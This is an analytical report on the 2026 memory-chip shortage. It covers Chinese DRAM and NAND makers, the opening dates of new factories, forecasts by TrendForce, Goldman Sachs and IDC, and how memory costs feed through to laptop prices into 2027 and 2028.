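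The strongest evidence concerns Chinese companies. CXMT's prospectus lists Lenovo and several phone makers as clients, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026).

| Company | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor, Transsion | CXMT's prospectus | Confirmed customers |
| HP, Asus, Acer | Nikkei's unnamed sources | Probably buying small amounts |
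| Corsair (memory sticks) | CXMT chips in sticks sold in China, according to Liao | Probably buying |
| Dell | Reports of testing and adoption | Unconfirmed |
| Apple | Reports of talks and tests | No confirmed purchase |

Lenovo buys memory from CXMT, a Chinese supplier, but still expected high memory prices to last through 2030. It may know something about how much CXMT can deliver, although CXMT's prospectus doesn't show how much Lenovo buys or where it sells the laptops containing that memory.

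### Whether Chinese memory is cheaper

CXMT mostly follows the big three's prices. Nikkei's sources said CXMT's quotes were no lower than Samsung's. Tom's Hardware reports that shop prices for DDR5 kits with CXMT chips also track prices for kits with the big three's chips, even though the CXMT kits are harder to run above their rated speed.

The best evidence of a discount is Wang and colleagues' estimate that CXMT's average DRAM price was only 5–10% below the big three's in the first quarter of 2026. They expect the gap to widen, but mainly because the big three are selling more server memory, which is more expensive. A lower average doesn't mean Acer could buy the same laptop chip for less.

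CXMT has raised its prices sharply. Wang and colleagues estimate that its average price rose by 68% in the last quarter of 2025 and 57% in the first quarter of 2026, to about 2.6 times its earlier level. SK Hynix's average price roughly doubled over the same two quarters. CXMT's rose faster partly because it sells almost no HBM, whose prices rose more slowly.

CXMT could afford to charge much less. Its gross margin was 89.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026), so a chip that sold for 100 yuan cost about 10.5 yuan to make. At half the price, its gross margin would still be 79%. But CXMT gains nothing from a discount while it can sell everything it makes, and it has new factories to pay for.

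CXMT's behaviour could change once supply exceeds demand. Counterpoint Research thinks the company needs at least 15% of the market to survive in the long run, which gives it a reason to keep expanding and to win customers with lower prices. The city of Hefei's investment funds supported it through nearly a decade of losses, so its owners may be more patient than most shareholders. But Wang and colleagues estimate that its DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than the big three's, so CXMT would start losing money first in a long price war.

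CXMT is therefore more likely to deepen a fall in prices than to start one. PC makers can still use it as a bargaining tool, and Chen may have had this in mind when he called Chinese supply disruptive. A purchasing manager who has tested CXMT's chips can more credibly threaten to turn down a bad quote from Samsung, but the threat is weak because CXMT has so few chips to offer.

### YMTC and the price of SSDs

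YMTC already has a larger share of the NAND flash market than CXMT has of the DRAM market. Counterpoint Research put YMTC at 14% of worldwide NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix (황, 2026, *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*). In October, Counterpoint gave a figure of 16.5% for the same quarter (권, 2026, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*). YMTC ranked fifth by revenue, because it sold fewer of the expensive SSDs that data centres use.

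YMTC wants to be the world's largest NAND flash supplier by the end of 2027, according to *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026). Its parent company applied in August to raise 33 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange, and plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan of that on upgrading production lines and the rest on research.

YMTC seems unlikely to become the largest NAND maker next year at its recent rate of growth. Its shipments rose by 5% in the second quarter, according to *中 YMTC "내년 세계 낸드 1위 목표"…삼성전자·SK하이닉스 추격* (권, 2026). Six more quarters at that pace would raise them by 34%. Even starting from the higher estimate of its market share, 16.5%, YMTC would reach only about 22% of the second quarter's world shipments. Samsung had 25% in that quarter, and its shipments will presumably grow too.

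YMTC can affect SSD prices without overtaking Samsung. Its shipments grew by 22% in a year, and that growth alone added about 2.5% to the world's supply. Its production lines were already running at nearly full capacity, though, so further growth has to come from new or upgraded equipment.

YMTC's pricing resembles CXMT's. In the first quarter of 2026 its average price was 173% above its 2025 average, and its parent's gross margin was 76.8%, up from 35.3%. Like CXMT, it is also shifting toward server customers, which Counterpoint Research expects to provide about 39% of YMTC's revenue in 2028, up from almost nothing in 2024. For now, though, most of its chips suit phones and PCs, and NAND prices had already begun to weaken by late 2026. Chinese supply is therefore more likely to lower the price of a laptop's SSD in 2027 than the price of its DRAM.

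### Kye's forecast and the module makers' doubts

Kyung-Hyeon Kye, who used to run Samsung's chip business, broadly agrees with Chen. In May 2026 he said at the National Academy of Engineering in Seoul that Chinese companies were expanding aggressively and that memory supply could surge in the second half of 2027 or early 2028, according to Outlook Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (2026). He also thought demand might weaken after 2028 if big technology companies did not earn enough from AI.

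Kye knows the industry better than Chen does and has less obvious reason to talk prices down. But his main number is hard to accept. He cited research that world memory capacity could reach six million wafers a month by the second half of 2027, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 2.5 million for DRAM at the end of that year. NAND flash would have to account for most of the other 3.5 million, which seems far too high. The six million figure may measure something else, such as wafers per quarter. Kye's dates are more plausible, but they seem to depend on more supply than CXMT plans to add.

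Chen Li-bai, Adata's chairman, thinks the Chinese expansion will do little to ease the shortage. He argues that Chinese makers cannot get enough equipment and need years to build factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*. C.K. Chang of Apacer seems to share some of this doubt. He warned that the big makers might cut module makers' supply by 70% in 2027, and he evidently didn't expect Chinese chips to replace it.

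Adata had more than NT$30 billion of chips in stock by late February, so its chairman profits when prices rise. His argument about equipment is reasonable for 2027, and the wafer forecasts support it, but it is a much weaker reason to expect ten years of shortage. CXMT is already adding wafer capacity faster than any of the big three, and the Shanghai site alone could eventually process more than 400,000 wafers a month, more than all of CXMT's factories combined at the end of 2026.

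## Estimating when supply will catch up with demand

Supply will probably come close to meeting demand in 2028, about a year later than Chen expects and at least two years earlier than Kwak expects. New factories will add little before then, so the shortage could end in 2027 only if demand weakened. For it to last through 2030, demand growth would have to speed up again after 2028, or memory makers would have to slow their expansion.

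### New factories and their opening dates

All three big makers have new DRAM factories on the way. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (July 2026) forecast that production would not pick up meaningfully until the second half of 2027, with substantial output only in 2028.

| Maker | Project | Expected date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by the end of 2026 | Mostly HBM |
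| SK Hynix | First Yongin factory | Production starts in February 2027 | DRAM, in stages |
| SK Hynix | Second Yongin factory, and M17 at Cheongju | About 2029, if building starts in 2027 | New wafer capacity |
| SK Hynix | Indiana plant | First cleanroom in October 2028 | HBM packaging, no wafers |
| Samsung | Added capacity in Korea | During 2027 | 80,000–100,000 wafers a month, mostly for HBM |
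| Samsung | HBM plant at Onyang | June 2028 | HBM4E and later generations |
| Micron | New and expanded factories | Substantial output in 2028, on TrendForce's general estimate | HBM and other DRAM |

The February date for Yongin comes from 财联社's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). It probably refers to the first wafers because, according to SK Hynix's prospectus, the first part of the cleanroom will open in the same quarter. Chips for customers would follow months later. The $4 billion Indiana plant will stack and connect DRAM chips that SK Hynix makes elsewhere. It may relieve a bottleneck in HBM packaging, but it cannot increase the number of DRAM chips produced.

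According to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026), SK Hynix has also committed 35.2 trillion won to the second Yongin factory and 19.1 trillion won to M17. The total is 54.3 trillion won, or about $41 billion. The 2029 date in the table assumes that construction moves at the same pace as at the first Yongin factory. The spending therefore doesn't support Chen's forecast, but it weakens Kwak's, because both factories could be producing well before the end of 2030. SK Hynix now plans to finish all four Yongin factories by 2033 instead of 2045.

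Micron spent more than $25 billion on capacity in its 2026 financial year and plans to spend much more in 2027, including over $10 billion more on buildings. Most of the chips from those buildings will come in 2028 or later.

Taiwan's Nanya, the fourth maker outside China, has been supplying some of the consumer DRAM that the big makers gave up to serve data centres, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). That helps makers of televisions and routers. But the big three and CXMT together make nearly all the world's DRAM, so even a large expansion by Nanya would hardly change when total supply catches up with demand.

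A TrendForce analyst told a Goldman Sachs webinar in October that Samsung and SK Hynix would each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports. Together, these additions equal roughly 7–9% of the world's DRAM capacity at the end of 2026, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. Most of Samsung's addition will go to HBM, so most of the growth in ordinary DRAM will have to come from newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer. SK Hynix's managers said in October that gains in bits per wafer were getting harder to achieve, according to 董. The managers have an interest in saying so, but their claim is consistent with TrendForce's account.

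### What cloud companies' budgets imply

In August, TrendForce expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 50% in 2027, after the 98% rise in 2026, and memory's share of that spending to grow from 47% to 68%. The table shows the resulting amounts, with total spending in 2025 set to 100.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | | 93 | 202 |
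| Everything else | | 105 | 95 |

Spending on memory would rise by 117%, while spending on everything else would fall by 9%. This is hard to believe, because the rest includes the processors, buildings and power equipment that make the memory useful. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, only about 44% of it on memory, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年存储芯片价格或跌两成 但股价或已反映风险* (2026). The two forecasters may differ in how they count the HBM attached to AI processors. Even so, TrendForce's figure looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

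The factory capacity needed depends only on the amount of memory bought, but much of the extra spending comes from higher prices. We can separate the effects of volume and price using Goldman's forecasts for 2027. For server DRAM and SSDs, the table below uses Goldman's price forecasts for SK Hynix's conventional DRAM and NAND flash, so those two rows are approximate.

| Kind of memory | Volume | Average price | Spending |
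|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | +66% | +103% | +236% |
| Server DRAM, without HBM | +32% | +32% | +74% |
| Data-centre SSDs | +48% | +20% | +78% |

If cloud companies bought 45% more memory, the average price would have to rise by about 50% for spending to grow as much as TrendForce forecast. So a budget can more than double without demand for chips doubling.

By July some cloud companies were spending more cash than they earned, and TrendForce thought the cost of memory might threaten their investment plans. But a fall in memory prices would free money for more servers. By TrendForce's figures, a 20% price cut in 2027 would release about 14% of the cloud companies' budgets. They could not spend all of it on memory, because they also need processors and electricity, but the savings are a reason to think Kwak is right that demand would moderate rather than collapse.

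In October, SK Hynix also cited a forecast that the electricity capacity cloud companies had secured would more than double in 2027. This is fairly good evidence that the companies intend to build data centres, but it doesn't show that they will build them on time. Ganglani reports that investors were worried about bottlenecks in construction.

### What changed in November

On 25 November, TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). These forecasts still represent growth of 69% and 29%. Together they total about $1.57 trillion, 23% more than the $1.28 trillion that TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecast in May. TrendForce had raised its estimates a great deal over the summer, and the November cut reversed only part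 of that increase.

Other forecasters were never so optimistic. In August, Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue of $1,076 billion in 2027, up 28% from 2026. The gap of almost $500 billion between the two forecasts mostly reflects different price assumptions, since no forecaster expects factory output to change that much in a single year.

The cut followed the drop in Chinese cloud companies' orders. American companies had made up for the lost DRAM orders but not the lost SSD orders, so TrendForce now expects a surplus of NAND flash. It expects DRAM to stay tight all year, with contract prices rising less each quarter and possibly levelling off in the second half.

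Two days later TrendForce went further and forecast that contract prices for all kinds of DRAM would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, as supply kept growing and server shipments slowed. すまほん!! lists the reasons it gave for caution:

- The result of the American midterm elections could affect how fast companies build data centres.
- Nvidia might change how it helps to finance the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.
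- New American export rules limit the supply of advanced AI chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

TrendForce also described a worse case, in which conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. According to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), this would require server makers to cut their orders further and buyers throughout the supply chain to use up their stocks. Both seem possible, given how much memory PC makers were stockpiling in 2026.

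So far, though, these worries had slowed DRAM buying only slightly, and TrendForce thought their effect on demand was still unclear, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The case for falling prices in 2028 depends more on the factories, whose opening dates are known, than on any drop in demand so far.

The 2028 date is less certain than the news reports suggest. On 27 October the TrendForce analyst at Goldman's webinar still expected DRAM prices to rise through the first half of 2028. A month later TrendForce expected them to be falling by then, which moved its turning point about half a year earlier. It had also wrongly expected prices to fall in early 2026. A reasonable margin of error for its new date is at least two quarters either way.

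### Why SSD memory should turn first

권 reports that TrendForce expects overall NAND contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, with the decline spreading to all products from the second quarter. NAND makers are raising their capital spending by 26.7%, to $29.9 billion, and moving to chips with more layers. TrendForce expects this to raise their bit output by 25–30% in 2027. Chen's forecast that parts would get cheaper around the middle of 2027 is therefore quite plausible for SSDs, and might even be slightly late.

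Goldman expects SK Hynix's average NAND price to be 20% higher in 2027 than in 2026, but prices could still fall during 2027, because a yearly average can rise while the price falls. If a chip costs $60, $80, $100 and $110 in the four quarters of 2026, it averages $87.50. If the price then drops by 3% every quarter, the 2027 average is $102, which is still 17% higher. Comparing forecasts therefore requires checking whether they refer to yearly averages or quarterly changes.

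Goldman and TrendForce differ on whether NAND will be in surplus. Goldman expects supply to fall 2.2% short of demand in 2027 and 0.3% short in 2028. Such estimates can be off by a few per cent either way, and the spot price had already dropped by a fifth in November 2026, which supports TrendForce's forecast of a surplus.

### How far DRAM prices would rise and fall

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the third and fourth, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% (1.05 × 1.03) and 31% (1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05) higher than at the end of 2026. If prices are flat in the second half, which TrendForce considered possible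 a week later, the increase for the year would be 8–19%.

Counterpoint is slightly more optimistic for buyers and expects prices to stabilise around mid-2027. Chen's argument about parts requires DRAM to get cheaper, but neither forecaster expects that to happen by then.

Goldman expects SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise by 32% in 2027 and fall by 19% in 2028, and Samsung's to follow almost the same course. Before November, it expected SK Hynix's price to fall by only 5% in 2028. Most of the 32% rise comes from increases during 2026, so it is roughly consistent with TrendForce's path. The midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly ranges imply an average price for 2027 29% above the average for the last three quarters of 2026.

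Combining the two forecasts gives an estimate of how cheap DRAM would get. If the price in the second quarter of 2026 is set at 100, TrendForce's midpoints put it at about 130 at the end of 2026 and 155 at the end of 2027. For the 2028 average to be 19% below the 2027 average, as Goldman forecasts, the price would have to fall by about 10% every quarter, to about 102 by the end of 2028. DRAM would then still cost about as much as in mid-2026, when the price was already about three times what it had been a year earlier.

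### A simple model of supply and demand

Goldman's estimates for the whole DRAM market, including HBM, show how the shortage could end. The demand figures come from *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成* (陳, 2026). The supply growth for 2027 is derived from the other figures and is not Goldman's own.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| Growth in supply | | about 23% | 22% |
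| Shortfall | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

If demand in 2026 is 100 units, supply is 95.9. In 2027 demand rises to 124 and supply to 117.7, so the gap widens. In 2028 demand reaches 145 and supply 143. If both keep growing at their 2028 rates, supply would exceed demand by about 3% in 2029.

CXMT's expansion accounts for part of the growth in supply, and weak sales of PCs and phones hold back demand. Goldman expects PC makers to use 2% less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. The biggest change is in servers, whose demand for DRAM other than HBM grows by 63% in 2026, 32% in 2027 and 21% in 2028 in Goldman's forecast. The shortage ends in this forecast because AI demand grows more slowly, though it keeps rising.

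The table below applies the same arithmetic to different estimates of the 2026 shortfall. It assumes supply grows 23% a year and shows the fastest yearly growth in demand that would still let supply catch up by each date. TrendForce estimated the shortfall at 1–2%, and SemiAnalysis put it at a high single-digit percentage. The last row uses the 20% shortfall that Chey described in March.

| Shortfall in 2026 | Ends by 2027 | Ends by 2028 | Ends by 2030 |
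|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (TrendForce) | 21.2% | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| 4.1% (Goldman) | 18.0% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| 8% (SemiAnalysis) | 13.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| 20% (Chey) | −1.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% |

If demand grows 18% a year from Goldman's starting point, the shortage ends in 2027, but if it grows 22% a year, the shortage lasts past 2030. The difference between Chen's forecast and Kwak's is therefore four percentage points of annual growth. In its November report alone, Goldman raised its estimate of demand growth by five points for 2026 and four for 2027. Nobody, including Chen and Kwak, can forecast demand precisely enough to name the year the shortage will end with confidence.

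For the shortage to end in 2027, demand would have to grow by no more than about 21%, even if the starting gap is as small as TrendForce estimates. Goldman expects 24%, and SK Hynix expects a figure in the mid-20s. BNP Paribas is the exception among the banks. Its analyst Karl Ackerman thinks supply and demand could come close to balance by the middle of 2027, about a year earlier than he had previously expected, 陳 reports. His reasons are new capacity, doubts about data-centre investment in 2028, and weak sales of PCs and phones. The doubts about 2028 would affect the market in 2027 only if cloud companies started to cut their orders in advance.

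Goldman forecasts a supply gap of 1.2% in 2028. If supply keeps growing by 22% a year, demand would have to grow by more than 21% a year in 2029 and 2030 for the shortage to last that long, up from the 17% Goldman forecasts for 2028. SK Hynix thinks self-driving cars and robots will drive demand in the longer term, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. They might, but it is hard to find estimates of robots' memory use that are large enough to justify building a factory.

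Supply growth could also slow. If demand kept growing by 17% a year, makers could preserve a small shortage to the end of 2030 by keeping supply growth below about 18% a year. SK Hynix already plans to install machines only as demand requires, and the TrendForce analyst thought suppliers might adjust the pace of their expansion. Kwak's forecast might then come true partly because of his and his competitors' decisions. But that would require restraint from several companies, including CXMT, which wants to triple its market share.

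The model treats demand as fixed, but how much memory people want depends on the price. Goldman expects conventional DRAM to get about 20% cheaper in 2028, while supply is still 1.2% below demand. Prices can fall before the gap closes because buyers who see new factories opening stop stockpiling and bargain harder. Chen could therefore be right that memory will get cheaper even if Kwak is right that his largest customers will still want more than he can make.

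### What a slowdown in AI spending would do

Goldman's central forecast is that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will grow by a little over 10% in 2028, to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Goldman also calculated that if spending did not grow at all that year, the companies would spend $55 billion less on memory than in the central forecast, or about 11% less. Assuming they use half of the world's DRAM, buying 11% less of it would lower total demand by 5.5% and turn the shortfall of 1.2% into a surplus of about 4.5%.

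One year of flat spending would thus be enough to cause a glut in 2028. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because Goldman assumed that memory makers could not sell the unwanted chips to anyone else. In practice, PC and phone makers would buy some of them at lower prices, which is how a slowdown in AI would help Acer. Long-term agreements would reduce the harm to memory makers.

The Bank of Korea made a similar calculation. On 27 October it warned that Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast if the big American technology companies curbed their spending on infrastructure, Ganglani reports. Korea exported more than $800 billion of goods in the first nine months of 2026, so the loss would be serious but not a collapse. Goldman's figures imply a loss of about the same size if cloud spending fell by 20%. Memory purchases would fall by $144 billion, and Samsung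 and SK Hynix, which together have 69% of the market, would lose about $99 billion in sales, not counting any fall in prices.

The central bank was estimating the cost of a slowdown rather than predicting one. Still, it doesn't buy or sell memory, and it took the possibility seriously enough to warn about it one day before SK Hynix repeated its forecast that the shortage will last to 2030.

Investors seem to expect a worse outcome than Goldman does. Goldman calculated that the two companies' share prices in late November roughly matched a scenario in which cloud spending stops growing in 2028 and memory sells for 40% less than in its central forecast. It considered this scenario too pessimistic and kept recommending both shares. That makes its forecast of falling memory prices more credible, because a bank recommending a share has little reason to exaggerate bad news about it.

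Morgan Stanley gives a similar date. It warned on 9 November that factories starting up from late 2027 could reduce memory makers' profitability from 2028, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. The bank has no obvious stake in Chen's argument or Kwak's. But banks often copy each other's forecasts, so their agreement on 2028 should count for less than several independent estimates.

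### Micron's and Adata's longer shortages

Micron's managers expect supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. According to 张, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said in November that Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 capacity and that customers wanted more over the next five years than it could promise. The company had signed 26 long-term agreements, backed by $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments.

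Goldman agrees with Micron about 2027, which it thinks could be the tightest year for DRAM in more than 15 years, but disagrees about 2028. Micron knows its customers' plans better than a bank does, but those customers have reasons to ask for more than they need, and Micron cannot know how much its competitors will produce. Micron's investors were not convinced either, and its shares fell 11% on 24 November, around the time that Ackerman cut his price target from $1,700 to $775. Even if Micron is right about 2028, the market would have two more years to recover before Kwak's date of 2030.

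Adata's Chen Li-bai expects the longest shortage. He thinks memory and green electricity will be the world's two scarcest resources over the coming decade, according to TechRadar's *Adata boss says DRAM shortage to last another decade* (2026). He expects data centres, robots, self-driving cars, unmanned shops, smart homes and satellites to need more memory than the big three and the Chinese makers can supply. He also thinks manufacturers will expand cautiously this time, and that serious discussion of an AI bubble should wait until after 2030.

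He may well be right that all these machines will use memory, but a shortage lasts only while demand exceeds supply, and ten years is long enough to build several generations of factories. If supply grew by 23% a year, demand would have to grow by about 22.5% a year to stay ahead for a decade, and the world would then need more than seven times as much DRAM as in 2026. His point about caution is stronger, since a few large makers could keep memory expensive by building slowly. But they would have to hold back for ten years while earning margins of up to 80%, with CXMT ready to take any customer they turned away.

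## Working out when PC prices could fall

Chen was forecasting PC prices, which follow memory prices only partly and after a delay. If DRAM gets more expensive through the first half of 2027, as TrendForce expects, cheaper memory probably won't bring laptop prices down until 2028. Shops may cut prices earlier to clear unsold stock, so Chen could be right about late 2027 for a different reason from the one he gave.

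### How memory costs reach the price of a PC

A simple formula links the two:

Change in PC price ≈ memory and storage's share of the price × change in their cost × fraction the maker passes on

If memory and storage make up 28% of a laptop's price, a 10% rise in their cost makes the laptop 2.8% more expensive, assuming the maker passes on the full increase.

In late 2025, Chen said memory made up 8–10% of the total cost of a PC's parts, TechSpot reported. He said a 30–50% rise in DRAM prices had added 2–3% to the cost of a system. Multiplying memory's share by the price rise gives 2.4–5%. The actual increase was probably smaller because Acer still had cheaper stock and older supply contracts.

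The best figures for 2026 come from HP, one of the largest PC makers. Its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said memory and storage made up 15–18% of the bill of materials when HP's financial year began in November 2025. By the quarter that ended in October 2026 they were "closer to 40 percent", according to Alspach (2026), in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*. HP's figures include SSDs and Chen's don't, so the growth since late 2025 is best measured from HP's 15–18%.

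Suppose HP spent $100 on parts for a PC at the start of that year, including $16.50 on memory and storage. If the other parts still cost $83.50, memory and storage must have risen to about $56 to reach 40% of the total. That is 3.4 times their earlier cost, and it raises the total parts bill by 39%.

Ehsan (2026) points out in *HP Earnings* that a PC's retail price covers assembly, shipping, marketing and the margins of the PC maker and the shop, as well as the parts. If parts account for 70% of the retail price, which is an assumption, memory and storage now make up 28% of it. That share would be 24% if parts accounted for 60%, and 32% if they accounted for 80%.

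The formula fits the past year reasonably well. Memory and storage were about 11.6% of the retail price in late 2025 on the same assumption, so a 237% rise in their cost would add about 27% to that price. IDC estimates that the average PC worldwide cost 34.8% more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Brecher in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. Memory would explain most of that increase, with the rest coming from processors, other parts and a shift towards expensive models. The match is approximate because HP isn't the whole market.

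### How much of the cost PC makers pass on

HP has passed nearly all of its cost increase on to buyers. In the quarter to October, revenue in its PC division rose 14% while the number of PCs it shipped fell 29%, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per PC therefore rose about 61% (1.14 divided by 0.71). The division's operating margin fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026).

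If a PC brought in $100 a year earlier, it cost HP $94.20 and earned $5.80. It now brings in about $160.60, costs $155.80 and earns $4.80. HP's costs per PC rose by roughly $61.60 and its revenue by $60.60, so it recovered about 98% of the increase. Its margin halved, but its profit per PC fell by only about a sixth.

Part of the 61% comes from businesses buying premium machines, so consumer PCs are a better guide to what households pay. Ehsan reports that HP's consumer revenue fell 7% while consumer units fell 31%. That means revenue per machine rose 35%, almost exactly IDC's worldwide figure.

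HP wasn't alone in this. In July, IDC analysts Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) described PC makers raising prices faster than demand was falling.

PC makers may be slower to pass on savings. To get back to a 5.8% margin, HP would have to keep about $42 of any saving on a $1,500 laptop. Competition for a shrinking number of customers would push PC makers to cut prices, and it is hard to say which pressure would be stronger in the first few months.

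### Why the delay hurts Chen's date

Chen's estimate that changes in part prices take about half a year to reach finished PCs is plausible. If parts spend eight weeks in Acer's stock, assembly and shipping take six weeks, and the laptop spends ten weeks with distributors and shops, the total is 24 weeks. The six-week and ten-week figures are guesses.

A laptop on sale in summer 2027 would therefore contain memory that its maker bought around the start of the year, and one on sale in December would contain memory bought around midsummer. Chen's forecast that PCs will get cheaper between those dates depends on how parts prices move in the first half of 2027, when TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to rise by 8–19%.

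The delay protected buyers at the start of the boom. Acer and Asus left their list prices unchanged in late 2025 even as DRAM got more expensive, and TechSpot expected the effect to reach buyers mainly in the second and third quarters of 2026. The delay should hurt buyers in 2027. Brecher reports that IDC expects PC makers to have used up their cheaply bought memory and SSDs by Christmas that year, leaving them unable to make attractive holiday offers.

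### One laptop at the end of 2027

A hypothetical laptop sells for $1,500 in the summer of 2027 and contains $1,050 of parts. Its 16 gigabytes of DRAM cost $275, the contract price of a DDR4 laptop module of that size in September 2026. Its 512-gigabyte SSD costs $145, about the late-November spot price of the flash chips plus an allowance for the controller and assembly. Together they cost $420, or 40% of the cost of the parts and 28% of the laptop's price.

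The table shows how different changes in part prices during the first half of 2027 would affect the laptop's price by the end of the year. The percentage changes in part prices are illustrative.

| Case | DRAM | SSD | Change in cost | Price if the maker passes on everything | Price if it passes on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM flat, SSDs cheaper | 0% | −20% | −$29 | $1,471 (−1.9%) | $1,486 (−1.0%) |
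| Both cheaper | −15% | −30% | −$85 | $1,415 (−5.7%) | $1,458 (−2.8%) |
| Both dearer | +13% | +10% | +$50 | $1,550 (+3.4%) | $1,525 (+1.7%) |

Even a sharp fall in the prices of both kinds of memory would take less than 6% off the price of a PC, undoing only a small part of the rise since 2025. In the first case, the saving is smaller than the $42 HP would need to restore its margin, so shoppers might see none of it.

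TrendForce's forecast falls between the cases, with DRAM getting more expensive and SSDs cheaper. At the midpoints of its ranges, DRAM prices rise 13% by the middle of 2027, which adds $37 to the laptop. SSD prices would have to fall 25% in the same six months to offset that. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by no more than 5% in the first quarter, so they would have to fall another 21% in the second. That could happen in a glut, but the laptop seems more likely to cost slightly more at Christmas than in the summer. HP also expects processors to get more expensive, though by less than memory.

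A maker can cut the price much faster by installing less memory. Halving the laptop's DRAM to 8 gigabytes saves about $137, or 9% of the price, more than in any of the three cases. 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年PC涨价27.8%，2027年再涨15.7%，4GB机型或回归* (2026) reports that many entry-level laptops might go back to 4 gigabytes in 2027. HP has already responded with cheaper designs and different configurations, starting with a $699 Omnibook 5. The average price of a PC could therefore fall while a laptop with 16 gigabytes gets more expensive. A fair test of Chen's forecast should compare machines with the same memory and storage.

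### Discounts before memory gets cheaper

Weak demand can bring prices down first. Worldwide PC shipments fell 20.1% from a year earlier to 62.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Distributors and shops had bought heavily in the first half of the year to get ahead of price increases, and were now worried about having too much stock. IDC thought this could lead to promotions but did not expect prices anywhere near those of a year earlier.

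A shop with unsold laptops can ignore what it paid for them. Suppose it paid $1,350 for a laptop that isn't selling at $1,500. If it expects to get only $1,200 in three months, when a newer model is out, it is better off selling now for $1,300 and losing $50 than waiting and losing $150. But if a replacement will soon cost the shop $1,450, it has a good reason to keep the laptop. Rising memory costs therefore limit discounts, even when sales are poor.

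HP's interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, said that consumer demand had softened late in the quarter and that the company planned more promotions to clear inventory. IDC says some holiday deals in 2026 offered laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). At September's contract price, the memory alone would cost more than half of that. The sellers had probably either bought the memory much earlier or were willing to lose money on the laptops.

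Demand could be even weaker in 2027. HP thinks most customers who were going to replace their PCs for Windows 11 have done so, and IDC warns of a worsening economy. If shops order too much again in the first half of the year, they could be discounting PCs by the autumn. PC prices would then fall roughly when Chen expects, even if memory didn't get cheaper, but they would probably rise again once the shops had cleared their stock.

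### IDC's forecasts for PCs

IDC's forecast of early December 2026 is much gloomier than Chen's. The shipment figures in the table come from TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), and the prices from 新浪科技 and Brecher.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC shipments | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) | About 236 million (+4.0%) |
| Average PC price | +27.8% | +15.7% | Down a few per cent in the second half |

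The forecast implies that PC revenue will grow by about 10% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. HP similarly expects unit sales in 2027 to fall by a high-single-digit to low-double-digit percentage while revenue stays roughly flat, so it too must be expecting higher average prices. Both outlooks are consistent with Chen's statement that higher prices might sustain the industry's revenue.

The 15.7% rise for 2027 does not by itself contradict Chen, because it compares yearly averages. If the price was 100 in every quarter of 2025, IDC's figures put the fourth quarter of 2026 at about 135 and the average for 2027 at 148. Quarterly prices of 143, 152, 150 and 147 would give that average, with a peak in the middle of 2027 and then a decline, as Chen expects. But IDC expects the first fall in the second half of 2028, a year later than he does.

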